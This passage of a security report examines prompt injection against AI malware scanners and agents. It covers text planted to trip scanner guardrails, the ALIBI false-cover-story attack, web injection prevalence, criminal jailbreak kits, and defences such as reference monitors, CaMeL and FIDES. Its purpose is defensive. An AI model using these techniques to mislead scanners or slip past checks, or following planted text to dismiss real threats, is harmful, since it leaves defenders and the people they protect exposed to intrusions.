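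SentinelLABS also mentions an "Anthropic Magic String" in the leaked Shai-Hulud code, intended to stop Claude Code from analysing the code. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* more specifically locates the string on the GitHub account of someone who had copied and extended the leaked code. OX Security suspected that this person was connected to the worm's makers but couldn't confirm it.

### The same file in different settings

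A model may decline a request because of its training, or a guardrail, a separate filter that inspects the model's inputs or outputs, may block the answer. The difference matters for scanning because a guardrail can withhold an analysis that the model was able to produce.

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested this with a Shai-Hulud package for JavaScript. The file opened with text made to look like classified documents about weapons. JFrog, where Cohen works, sells tools for securing third-party code. Cohen gave the same file to several models through chat websites, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a program that runs models locally:

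| Model | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Every setting tested, including the Claude Code agent | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | Programming interface | Guardrail blocked the analysis |
| Gemini | Chat website | Caught the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek | Not broken down by setting | Caught the malware and the planted text |
| Qwen | Local computer | Caught the malware and the planted text |

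This is the clearest evidence that the refusal method can work. In the blocked cases, the models had recognised the threat, but the user did not receive the finding. Cohen watched the model point out the scrambled code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

The Gemini results also show that a team can't predict how a model will behave in one setting by testing it in another. An analyst might try a suspicious file on the chat website, get a good answer, and then build a scanner on the programming interface, where the guardrail blocks the same file.

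Cohen tested one file and doesn't give the exact model versions or the number of attempts, so the results don't show how often each product refuses malware in general. Cohen also expects the results to change as suppliers adjust their guardrails. A scanner could therefore start or stop refusing such files even if its operator changes nothing.

### Why a refusal has to count as no result

A refusal becomes dangerous when the surrounding software treats it as approval. A simple program might block a package if the model's answer contains the word "malicious" and install it otherwise. That program would install the package after a refusal, an empty answer or an answer that stops halfway, because none of these contains the word.

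The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model wrongly calls a share m of malicious files clean and refuses to judge a share r. If the software lets refused files through, then

share missed = m + r

If it sends refused files to another check, which misses a share c of them, then

share missed = m + r × c

If m is 5%, r is 30% and c is 20% (invented figures), the scanner misses 35% of malicious files in the first case and 11% in the second. An attacker who finds text that reliably triggers the guardrail can raise r to nearly 100% for their own files. The scanner would then miss nearly all of those files in the first case and about 20% in the second.

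Cohen recommends sending refused files to conventional analysis, to a person, or to a sandbox, an isolated machine where a program can run under observation. Zscaler gives the same advice and says that a scanner should never clear a file it has refused to analyse. Cohen's sample contained plenty that conventional checks could detect. The package was presented as containing only type definitions, which describe the kinds of data a program uses. Such a package does not need to run anything during installation, but this one ran a script that decoded and executed a large block of scrambled text.

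Sending refused files elsewhere creates extra work. If a scanner checks 10,000 harmless packages a day and refuses 0.5% of them, 50 packages a day need another check. ESET warns that attackers could also cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. A SOC can reduce the work by running the automated checks first and giving people only the packages that remain doubtful. It can hold those packages back in the meantime, because developers can usually wait a day for a new version.

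Deciding how cautious the guardrail itself should be is harder. Suppliers have good reasons to stop a model from explaining live malware or weapons to a stranger, and Cohen agrees that blocking is usually right in a chat window. But a malware analyst has to work with dangerous material, and an attacker can use such material to set off the guardrail. Cohen warns that making a model more cautious can therefore give an attacker a more reliable way to switch it off.

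Turning off every filter would solve this problem but would also allow the misuse that the filters are meant to prevent. A supplier could instead relax them for customers it has checked. A scanning company could also keep a second model, possibly on its own computers, for files that the first refuses. Qwen's success with Cohen's file makes that option look promising, but one file isn't enough to tell whether a local model is good enough at the rest of the job.

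A file that triggers a guardrail refusal deserves more suspicion than one that doesn't, because ordinary packages rarely contain requests for help with nuclear weapons. Cohen and Fetterman both recommend treating text aimed at an AI analyst as evidence about the file. Removing comments before the model reads the code would lose that evidence. It would also have missed the string in the npm package that Koi found, because that string was part of the code, not a comment.

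### A false story without any orders

Choi and colleagues, at 78ResearchLab in Seoul, tested whether an attacker could mislead a model without giving it any instructions. In their attack, called ALIBI, they took 50 malicious Windows programs and added a false account to each that presented the program as legitimate security software. The programs still used the same suspicious functions, and the scanner still listed those functions for the model.

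Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated 35 of the original files malicious and given the other 15 a weaker verdict. The main results cover those 35. Each model judged each altered file once:

| Model | Benign | Suspicious or undecided | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Direct orders to call the files benign changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to benign, but the false story misled it about 86% of the time.

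GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never classified a file as benign, but a weaker verdict can still help an attacker by moving the file down the analysts' queue. When the models still classified a file as malicious, their stated confidence fell by an average of 0.07 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.02 for Claude, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The figures for these two models may exaggerate the effect. Choi and colleagues selected the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts, so GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude may have rated some of them only suspicious even without the story. In the paper, GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both with and without it.

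The story works because the model has to interpret evidence that often has more than one reasonable reading. Spyware monitors other programs, records the screen and starts automatically with the computer, but some security products do the same for legitimate purposes. As with the cover stories that attackers plant in logs, a model that accepts the story is still following the operator's instructions.

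Other results support this explanation. Gemini called 14 of the 35 files benign when the added text made only a general claim that the file was harmless, and 29 when it also gave a reason for the suspicious behaviour. The attack was weaker on 40 malicious Linux files. Many of these resembled programs for taking over routers and other connected devices, so a story about security software fitted them less well. Gemini rated 16 of the 40 benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro gave one file a verdict weaker than malicious and Claude gave three such verdicts.

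Probability theory shows how much weight such a story deserves. The odds that a file is malicious should change as follows:

odds after reading the story = odds before × P(story | malicious) / P(story | harmless)

P(story | malicious) is the chance that a malicious file would contain the story, and P(story | harmless) is the chance that a harmless file would. Suppose the other evidence puts the odds at 9 to 1 that a file is malicious. If malware authors and honest developers are equally likely to include the story, the odds should stay at 9 to 1. A model that treats the story as 50 times as likely in a harmless file as in a malicious one will reduce the odds to 9 to 50, or about a 15% chance that the file is malicious.

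Anyone can type a company's name and a description of its product, so finding them in a program should barely change the estimated odds that it is malicious. It might even raise those odds. When Claude kept its verdict of malicious, it often reasoned that real products rarely contain text justifying their behaviour to an analyst. It also compared the functions the program used with those the claimed product would need.

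This also limits Fetterman's argument that defenders can always detect text aimed at a model. The text has to be readable, but a false product description can look much like a real one. A scanner that searches for orders addressed to an AI would find FRUITSHELL's comment but could miss ALIBI's story.

### Checking the story against the file

Choi and colleagues tried to make Gemini more sceptical by changing the system prompt. In the new prompt, they told it that the attacker controlled the strings, section names and other descriptive details, and that it should treat any claims in them as unverified. They didn't mention cover stories. In a fresh comparison, Gemini called 29 of 35 malicious files benign with the original prompt and 15 of 35 (42.9%) with the new one. Gemini called no file benign only under the new prompt, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

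Choi and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary software check the claims before the model sees them. If a program is digitally signed, the scanner can verify the signature and compare the name on it with the company named in the strings. It can also compare the file's size and version number with those of the real product. The model would then receive each claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted. Choi and colleagues did not build this system, so its effect is unknown. It should work best against an attacker who claims to be a well-known company, since a small developer's unsigned program may give the scanner little to compare.

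A valid signature doesn't prove that code is safe either. Zscaler describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript packages. The attackers ran their code inside the project's automated build system and published 84 malicious files in six minutes. Each file had a valid signed record that accurately stated where it was built, because the attackers had used the project's real build system. Signature checks would expose someone impersonating a company, but they can't detect an attacker who has taken over the company's own systems.

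Conventional antivirus software isn't a complete backup. Windows Defender detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, but 10 of those 39 escaped it after Choi and colleagues added the story. The additions changed file features that Defender's detection rules relied on; Defender doesn't interpret the story as a model does. A team that uses both antivirus software and a model can't assume that the two will fail independently, since one change to a file may affect both.

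The success rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably overstates the danger with newer models, because that model dates from 2025. In Canale's tests on security alerts, described earlier, Gemini 4 resisted planted instructions but still accepted some false explanations. But Choi and colleagues used a fixed story and allowed the attacker only one attempt per file. An attacker who could see the verdicts and revise the story might do better.

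All of these results come from scanners that examine a file without running it. ALIBI leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, so a sandbox would still record any attempt to steal passwords or contact the attacker's server. Malware authors have long tried to evade sandboxes too. Skynet, for example, checked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine, which most sandboxes use.

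## Estimating how common the attacks are and how fast they are growing

Malware authors have started planting text for AI scanners, and researchers have misled several scanners in tests. Neither fact tells an operator how often to expect an attack. The expected number of successful attacks on a system in a year is

n × a × s

where n is the number of pieces of outsiders' text that the model reads in the year, a is the share of them that contain an attack, and s is the share of those attacks that work.

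People who say prompt injection is growing may mean that n is rising, because organisations give models more to read, or that a is rising, because attackers plant more text. There is good evidence that security teams are using models more. The evidence about attackers is weaker because much of it comes from companies counting what their own products flag.

### How widely security teams use models

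Four recent surveys asked about AI in security work. ISC2 (2025), a professional body for cybersecurity staff, ran one, and the World Economic Forum (2026) reported another in its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*. The other two come from SANS, which trains security staff. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers people who work in or around a SOC, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a wider group of security and IT staff.

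| Survey | Published | Sample | Use AI for security | How far they have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2 | July 2025 | 436 | 30% | Another 42% were evaluating or testing tools |
| World Economic Forum | January 2026 | 804 | 77% | No breakdown |
| Crowley | June 2026 | 444 | 79% | 36% in a defined workflow, 43% outside one |
| Bromiley | July 2026 | 536 | 78% | Of the users, 21% in trials and 33% in early production |

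The rows don't form a trend. ISC2 asked whether teams had integrated AI tools into their operations, while the World Economic Forum asked about adoption more loosely and, according to AB magazine, also surveyed academics and people from civil society. Bromiley gives the only comparison between years, a rise from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. The rise is too large to be chance, but all 536 respondents worked for organisations that were already using AI or planning to, so 78% is probably too high for security teams in general. The SANS Institute also lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Google, Microsoft and several security companies, and Bromiley works for a security company.

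Businesses as a whole use AI much less. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* cites official figures showing that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up 6.5 percentage points in a year, and that 11.8% used it to analyse written language.

The surveys also count some AI that nobody can manipulate with written instructions because it doesn't read sentences, such as a machine-learning program that learns each employee's usual login times and flags exceptions. Bromiley asked about generative AI separately, and 56% of respondents said their teams used it to analyse logs, which is the use in which an intruder's text reaches a language model.

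Only 7% of the AI users in Bromiley's survey described their deployment as fully autonomous, which is between 5 and 6% of all respondents. When asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without human involvement, 37% chose alert triage and 30% chose confirming that a threat was real. In most organisations, then, a manipulated model's output still has to mislead a person before it has any effect.

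That protection depends on the person who checks the output. The 43% of Crowley's respondents who use AI outside a defined workflow may include analysts who paste a suspicious log entry into a general chatbot. A map of the SOC's official tools would not show this route, and the analyst would have no set procedure for verifying the answer.

### What a fivefold rise in detections measures

Check Point Research's detections of longer malicious payloads (text meant to manipulate the model) rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, according to its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). In May, these detections approached 1% of the prompts the company observed.

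The figure counts texts that a detector classed as both malicious and long, so it includes failed attempts and excludes short ones. Check Point Research's announcement doesn't give the number of prompts or customers behind it, so it is unclear whether the rise was widespread or came from a few customers.

Check Point describes the increase as "consistent with" indirect prompt injection becoming routine, because long payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and tool results. That is plausible, but the company inferred the method of attack from the length of the payloads. Agents also put whole documents into the context, so as more organisations use agents, harmless inputs get longer too, and a detector has more long text that it could flag as suspicious.

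That pace can't have lasted. If the share had started at 1% in May and kept growing fivefold every two months, it would have reached 5% in July, 25% in September and more than 100% in November. A two-month rise may be the start of a trend, or it may result from one large campaign or a change in the detector.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the detector matters. Suppose it catches a share d of real attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless prompts. Then

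share flagged = a × d + (1 − a) × f

If 0.2% of prompts are attacks and nothing harmless is flagged, raising the detection rate d from 20% to 80% raises the share of prompts flagged from 0.04% to 0.16%. The chart would show fourfold growth even though the share of attacks had not changed. False alarms can also inflate the share flagged. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks (a), and the detector flags 80% of attacks (d) and 0.9% of harmless prompts (f), it flags about 1% of all prompts, but only about one in twelve of those is an attack. These numbers are invented, and Check Point's detector may be much better. Without its error rates, we can't tell from the "nearly 1%" figure how many prompts contain attacks.

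### Injected text on public web pages

Web pages are easier to study because anyone can search Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of web pages about once a month. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched roughly half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed injections.

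The review removed more than half of the 27,860 matches, leaving 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages belonging to 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). About eight pages per million contained an injection. This is a minimum, since the search missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages, pages behind a login, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents.

Most of the injected text had little to do with theft. Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. They then sorted the injections by purpose, and one injection could have several.

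| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, site or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these people are defending their own websites. An author may add an instruction forbidding AI companies to copy a biography, and a forum may plant a test that exposes automated accounts. These are technically injections and can spoil a legitimate assistant's answer, but they aren't evidence of organised crime.

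Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injected text worked. They took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of the 5,200 trials. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. Plain text was the riskiest format, at 3.9%, because it removed the formatting that showed the instruction was hidden. The rate for complete server responses was only 0.2%, but these were often too long for the models to process.

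These rates are far lower than many from the laboratory tests on logs, mainly because website owners wrote most of the text without a particular model in mind. The task involved no tools, so the figures don't show how often a web agent would take a harmful action.

A single snapshot can't show growth. The researchers also checked older copies of the affected pages and found the injection in 93% of the available copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. This shows that the text tends to stay online, but not how much the number of affected pages has grown, because the sample excludes pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025.

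For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched different months of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the purpose of each match, and had people check the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the percentage is hard to judge. A 32% rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 pages to 33, but would be hard to dismiss if it was from 2,500 to 3,300.

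Page counts can also jump because of one website. In Khodayari's collection, the same wording appeared on 1,463 pages from two hosts, an eighth of all affected pages. If those hosts had added the text between two of Google's snapshots, the page count would have risen sharply without any more people making attempts.

Google found little sophistication in the attacks. The few attempts at data theft were simpler than methods researchers had already published, and many of the destructive attempts looked like pranks or experiments. Google still forecasts, reasonably, that attacks will become more common and more advanced, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the work.

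Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports more alarming figures in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026). It found that 14.2% of injections aimed to destroy data, while Khodayari and colleagues put only 157 of their 15,387, about 1%, in the nearest category, which covers destructive commands. The two studies use different categories, and Unit 42 relied on detections from its own systems without giving a total. It rated severity by the attacker's intent, so a crude instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would follow it.

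Unit 42 also described what it believed was the first injection found in the wild targeting an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page's author stood to make money by selling glasses through a fake discount, and included 24 separate attempts to get the advertisement approved. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real advertisement checker.

### What criminals buy and copy

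Criminals manipulate models for two purposes, and a count that combines them is of little use to a deployer. One purpose is to get help with a crime. Check Point Research reports that phishing services, which rent out ready-made tools for stealing passwords, now include a language model with a jailbreak built in. Most criminals prefer jailbroken commercial models to models they run themselves. To keep a jailbreak working, some plant a configuration file that a coding agent loads and trusts in every session.

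In these cases the criminal is the user, and the model's developer set the safety rules. A furniture shop or a SOC may receive more convincing phishing emails as a result, but nobody has manipulated the model that the shop or SOC uses.

The other purpose is to get past a model that somebody else relies on. A 2026 bulletin from Check Point Research describes phishing campaigns that tried to mislead AI-powered filters by hiding text in emails, either making it too small to see or matching it to the background. This is direct evidence that criminals, as well as researchers, are trying to manipulate deployed security tools, although it doesn't show how many emails got through.

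Both kinds of attack can spread by copying. Someone who rents a kit doesn't need to know how its jailbreak works, and unrelated malware authors have already reused a comment addressed to AI scanners word for word. Of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, 95% use one of 54 wordings. Attempts could therefore multiply quickly without anyone inventing a better attack. Copied text is also the easiest to detect, so a large rise in detections could be mostly attacks that current models ignore.

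### Cases that never enter the count

Public records of software flaws omit many of the successful demonstrations. EchoLeak has an entry in the main catalogue, but Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid rewards for reports of the attacks on their code-review agents without publishing an advisory.

Suppliers have reasons not to publicise flaws. An advisory normally tells customers to install an update, but when a supplier fixes a flaw by changing its own servers or a system prompt, customers have nothing to install. Some findings also fall below a supplier's threshold for action. Microsoft, for example, decided that the overlong username fields in Windows logs needed no immediate fix, which left the problem to whoever connects a model to the log.

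These choices affect apparent growth as well as the total. If suppliers began to publish every reward they paid, the number of recorded cases would rise steeply even if attackers had done nothing new.

Successful attacks on a triage model are especially hard to count because the attacker wants no response. In Crowley's survey, the most common triggers for a SOC's response were alerts from laptops and servers (86%), automated alerts from the SIEM (78%) and reports from users (77%). A model that wrongly closes an alert produces none of these. Some other sign has to expose the intrusion, and then somebody has to investigate why the model dismissed the first alert.

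Many teams don't collect the information they would need to notice manipulation. Only 25% of respondents to Bromiley's survey tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had led them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The question didn't cover the cause, so manipulation could have caused some of those errors, and the teams may not know which.

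Bromiley also asked respondents which AI-enabled attacks they had observed or experienced, and 42% chose "adversarial attacks on AI models". That answer could cover a blocked jailbreak, poisoned training data or a successful injection. The figure shows that many security staff believe they have seen such an attack, but it can't be used to estimate how often these attacks happen.

Attack counts can overstate the problem by including failed attempts and understate it by missing hidden successes. Nobody has measured either error well enough to correct for it. It is reasonable to conclude that attempts are real, mostly crude and probably increasing, but neither the fivefold figure nor the 32% is a sound growth rate for planning.

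### An estimate for one system

An operator can make a better estimate by using local data to work out n, a and s separately for each source of text on the map. Published figures help only when they cover a similar source.

The easiest case is a general web research assistant that reads 10,000 pages a month, or 120,000 a year. If eight pages per million contain an injection, it will read about one injection a year. If the model follows 1.6% of them, one attack would succeed about every 65 years. With a small model reading plain text, for which Khodayari and colleagues measured a rate of 8%, one would succeed about every 13 years. Most of these successful attacks would only spoil a summary.

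Eight per million is a minimum, so the true risk could be much higher. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates than most, so the average for the whole web is a poor estimate of the risk to an assistant that compares products.

The web average is no guide at all to the furniture shop's product reviews. There the shop can check a random sample by hand. If it finds no attacks among m reviews, it can be about 95% confident that the true share is below

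3 / m

With 3,000 clean reviews, the limit is 0.1%. A shop that receives 20,000 reviews a year could therefore still get up to 20 attacks, so a clean sample doesn't justify an estimate of zero. If 5% of attacks work in tests on the shop's own model, it could expect up to one successful attack a year.

A random sample is weak evidence about attackers who have a reason to choose this particular organisation. For these attackers, it is better to ask who would gain, what an attempt would require, and whether they could see the result and try again. An intruder who is already probing a server can leave a message for the SOC's model with almost no extra effort. The operator can't know how many intruders will do this, but can calculate the risk for several assumed numbers.

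Suppose a SOC's model judges 20 alerts a year that come from real intrusions, and that planted text hides 15% of the alerts it appears in, the rate from one of the log tests with fields marked as untrusted:

| Share of intruders who plant text | Alerts hidden in a year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 3 |

The result varies twentyfold depending on a number nobody knows. The SOC doesn't need a better estimate if it could tolerate three hidden alerts a year because other detectors would catch the same intruders. If even one would be a disaster, the SOC should reduce s or stop letting the model make the decision, because waiting for better statistics won't help.

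Each estimate then needs to be multiplied by the harm a successful attack would do, which depends on what the model can access. One successful attack a year is tolerable if an assistant can only show a customer the wrong delivery date, but not if it can send every customer's address to a stranger.

To see whether attacks on its own system are growing, an operator can keep a dated sample of old inputs and run every new version of the detector on it. If a new version finds four times as many attacks in recent inputs, but also four times as many in the old sample, the detector has improved and the attackers may not have changed. Counting senders as well as messages also helps, as does recording attempts, instructions the model followed and harm separately. A rise in attempts alone may come from one person copying the same text into a hundred reviews.

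## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

An operator can try to reduce the number of successful attacks or the harm each one does. Filters and training reduce the number, but neither stops every attack, so it is safer to assume that some manipulation will succeed. Microsoft designs its assistants on this assumption, much as makers of operating systems limit what an attacker can do with a memory bug that nobody has found yet. David C suggests judging a design by its worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

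Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs. An operator can limit the harm by removing access that the task doesn't need, checking each proposed action outside the model, having a person approve important changes, and keeping outsiders' text away from the model that decides what to do.

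### Removing tools and data

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. The furniture shop's assistant needs to read only the signed-in customer's orders. Its order tool should therefore take the customer's identity from the login and ignore any customer number the model supplies, so that no message can make the assistant open somebody else's order.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends that an agent never have more access than its user, and that developers reduce its access further where they can. The further reduction matters because a single task rarely needs everything the user can open, and because the EchoLeak attack worked without Copilot exceeding the employee's permissions.

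Narrower tools also help. A standard command for finding files can run programs on the files it finds, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a tool that only searches. For an assistant that books appointments, they suggest a calendar tool that returns free times but not event descriptions, which can contain private data and untrusted text written by other people.

Some systems ask the model to choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, then switch off the others. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called Tool Filter, with GPT-4o on the simulated tasks of AgentDojo. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The remaining 20 show that an attacker may need only a tool that the task itself requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can only find and move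 files, which an attacker could still use to move private files to a public network drive.

### Checking each action outside the model

A checker is ordinary software that sits between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, and the checker compares the proposal with its rules and facts from other systems. For example, it could approve a refund only if the order belongs to the signed-in customer and has not already been refunded, and the amount is no more than £50.

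Security engineers call such a checker a reference monitor, an idea from a 1972 study by Anderson for the US Air Force. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists its three requirements. Every action must pass through it, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. The first requirement is easy to miss. A checker on Copilot's tools would not have stopped EchoLeak, which sent the data out through the chat window.

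Progent, a 2025 system by Shi and colleagues, checks the name and inputs of every tool call against a set of rules. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But a language model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them after reading tool results. An attacker can therefore try to get the rule-writing model to treat a harmful action as a routine part of the task.

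Narisetty and colleagues tried this attack with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Text aimed at the rule writer did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. That may be due more to the attack than to the defence, because disguising an order as routine probably also made the agent less likely to follow it. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools for agents on the same principle.

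An operator whose agent does one job can write the rules by hand, which leaves no rule-writing model to manipulate and avoids most of the extra calls. Handwritten rules don't help against an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as an email to an approved colleague containing the attacker's text. Narisetty and colleagues name this as the next attack to test.

### Asking a person to approve changes

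Some actions are sensible in one situation and harmful in another. Where no fixed rule can separate the two, a person can decide whether to allow the action. Microsoft relies on the user's consent where it can't otherwise prevent the harm, and accepts that this makes its products less convenient.

The usual objection is approval fatigue: people who have to approve many harmless requests stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions. They draw on research into mental fatigue and app notifications and don't measure the effect for agents, so its size is uncertain. Their case studies also show how an attacker could get past a careful reviewer:

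- Someone without technical training can't judge a long computer command.
- A user who talks to an assistant through a smartwatch can't easily check the text of an email.
- An outgoing email can carry stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.
- A coding agent can add a reference to a malicious package and wait for the developer to install it.

The best response is to ask people for approval less often and show them more when asking. An agent doesn't need approval to read an order status, and a checker can reject a forbidden action without asking anyone, so people are left with only a few decisions that matter. The approval screen should show the exact action, filled in by ordinary software, because a manipulated model could describe a harmful action as harmless. Cursor's approval dialog failed in the Invariant Labs experiment because it hid part of what the agent was about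 to send.

Exempting actions that look safe can be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an exemption for emails sent inside the company stops data from leaving but would still let an attacker tell a colleague to ignore a security alert.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The first three steps deal with a bad proposal after the model has made it. A developer can also arrange the system so that outsiders' text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

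| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Request any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, and the system then combines the answers | Falsify the answer about their own document |
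| Two models | A planning model uses tools but never reads outside text, and a second model reads it but has no tools | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the search that the message led to |

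The map-reduce design suits the CV screener. The criteria come from the recruiter's request and the job advertisement. A separate copy of the model then reads each CV and fills in a form with fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code ranks the forms. A candidate can still get the model to write "20 years" in their own form, but can't make it mark down the other candidates, because no copy of the model reads more than one CV.

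Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the remaining risk acceptable partly because a candidate could also rise in the ranking by sending an unusually good CV. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) applies a similar standard to leaks, based on whether an injection reveals anything about the user's data that ordinary input to the same task would not. The CV comparison is less reassuring for a recruiter, because a false CV may score as well as a strong one even though the candidate can't do the job.

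Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023. It works as follows when a user asks an assistant to send a document to the person named in an email:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and asks the second model to find the recipient's address in the email.
2. The second model reads the email and returns an address. Ordinary software stores the address under a label, such as VAR1.
3. The planning model asks to send the document to VAR1. It never sees the address itself.
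4. The software replaces the label with the address and sends the document.

Instructions in the email can't reach the planning model, so they can't add a step to the plan. But an attacker who writes the email can make the second model return the attacker's own address, and the software would then send the document there. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this as a gap between control and data, because the design stops an attacker from choosing the actions but not from supplying the values those actions use. CaMeL and FIDES are meant to close that gap. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues based their case for the six designs on reasoning about ten case studies and did not measure how often attacks succeed against them.

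### CaMeL: a program with labelled data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a defence called CaMeL in 2025. Its planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a second model whenever it needs to read outside text. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

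In the document example, the tag on the address shows that it came from a stranger's email, and the tag on the document lists the people who may read it. If the address isn't on that list, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a word Hardy used for permissions that a program held.

Outsiders' text can't change the program and tagged data can't go where the policy forbids, but these guarantees hold only if the user's request contains no text pasted from an attacker, the tags are correct and the policy covers the harmful cases.

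According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as much input and output text. CaMeL's developers also found ways to leak data past it. For example, if a program fetches a public web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner learns whether the word is there, although the program never sends the file. An error can reveal information in a similar way if private data determines when it stops the program.

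### FIDES: checking who wrote the data and who may read it

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed FIDES on the same principle, but it plans one step at a time. It gives every piece of data two labels, one for who could have written it and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces x and y, the labels combine as well:

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

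The symbol ∪ means everyone in either group, and ∩ means only those in both. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. All four could have influenced the summary if each could write to at least one of the documents.

The agent then follows two rules based on the labels. It may take a consequential action only if nobody untrusted could have influenced that choice, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The first rule resembles David C's advice on dropping a model's privileges, and Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 security model by Biba.

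On its own, the first rule would stop an agent from doing much after it opened its first email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted content from the planning model and shows it only a label. If a user asks the agent to look through three emails and enter any meeting request in the calendar, FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores their text under labels.
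2. A second model, with no tools, reads the text and answers whether it contains a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model sees that answer and nothing else from the emails.
4. If the answer is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants, which the software stores under another label.
5. The planning model asks the calendar tool to create an event from the stored details, and the software checks the request against the rules.

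An attacker can put a false meeting in the calendar but can't turn the request into a bank transfer. Allowing even a yes-or-no answer through breaks the strict version of the first rule, because the answer came from untrusted text. The operator has to decide that this is safe enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that usable systems often relax their guarantees like this, and that reviewers should examine where they do so.

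Restricting a model to a fixed set of answers limits how much information an attacker can pass through it. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a set of instructions. The restriction doesn't limit the harm a wrong answer can do, because one manipulated answer can still lead a security operations centre (SOC) to dismiss an intrusion as harmless.

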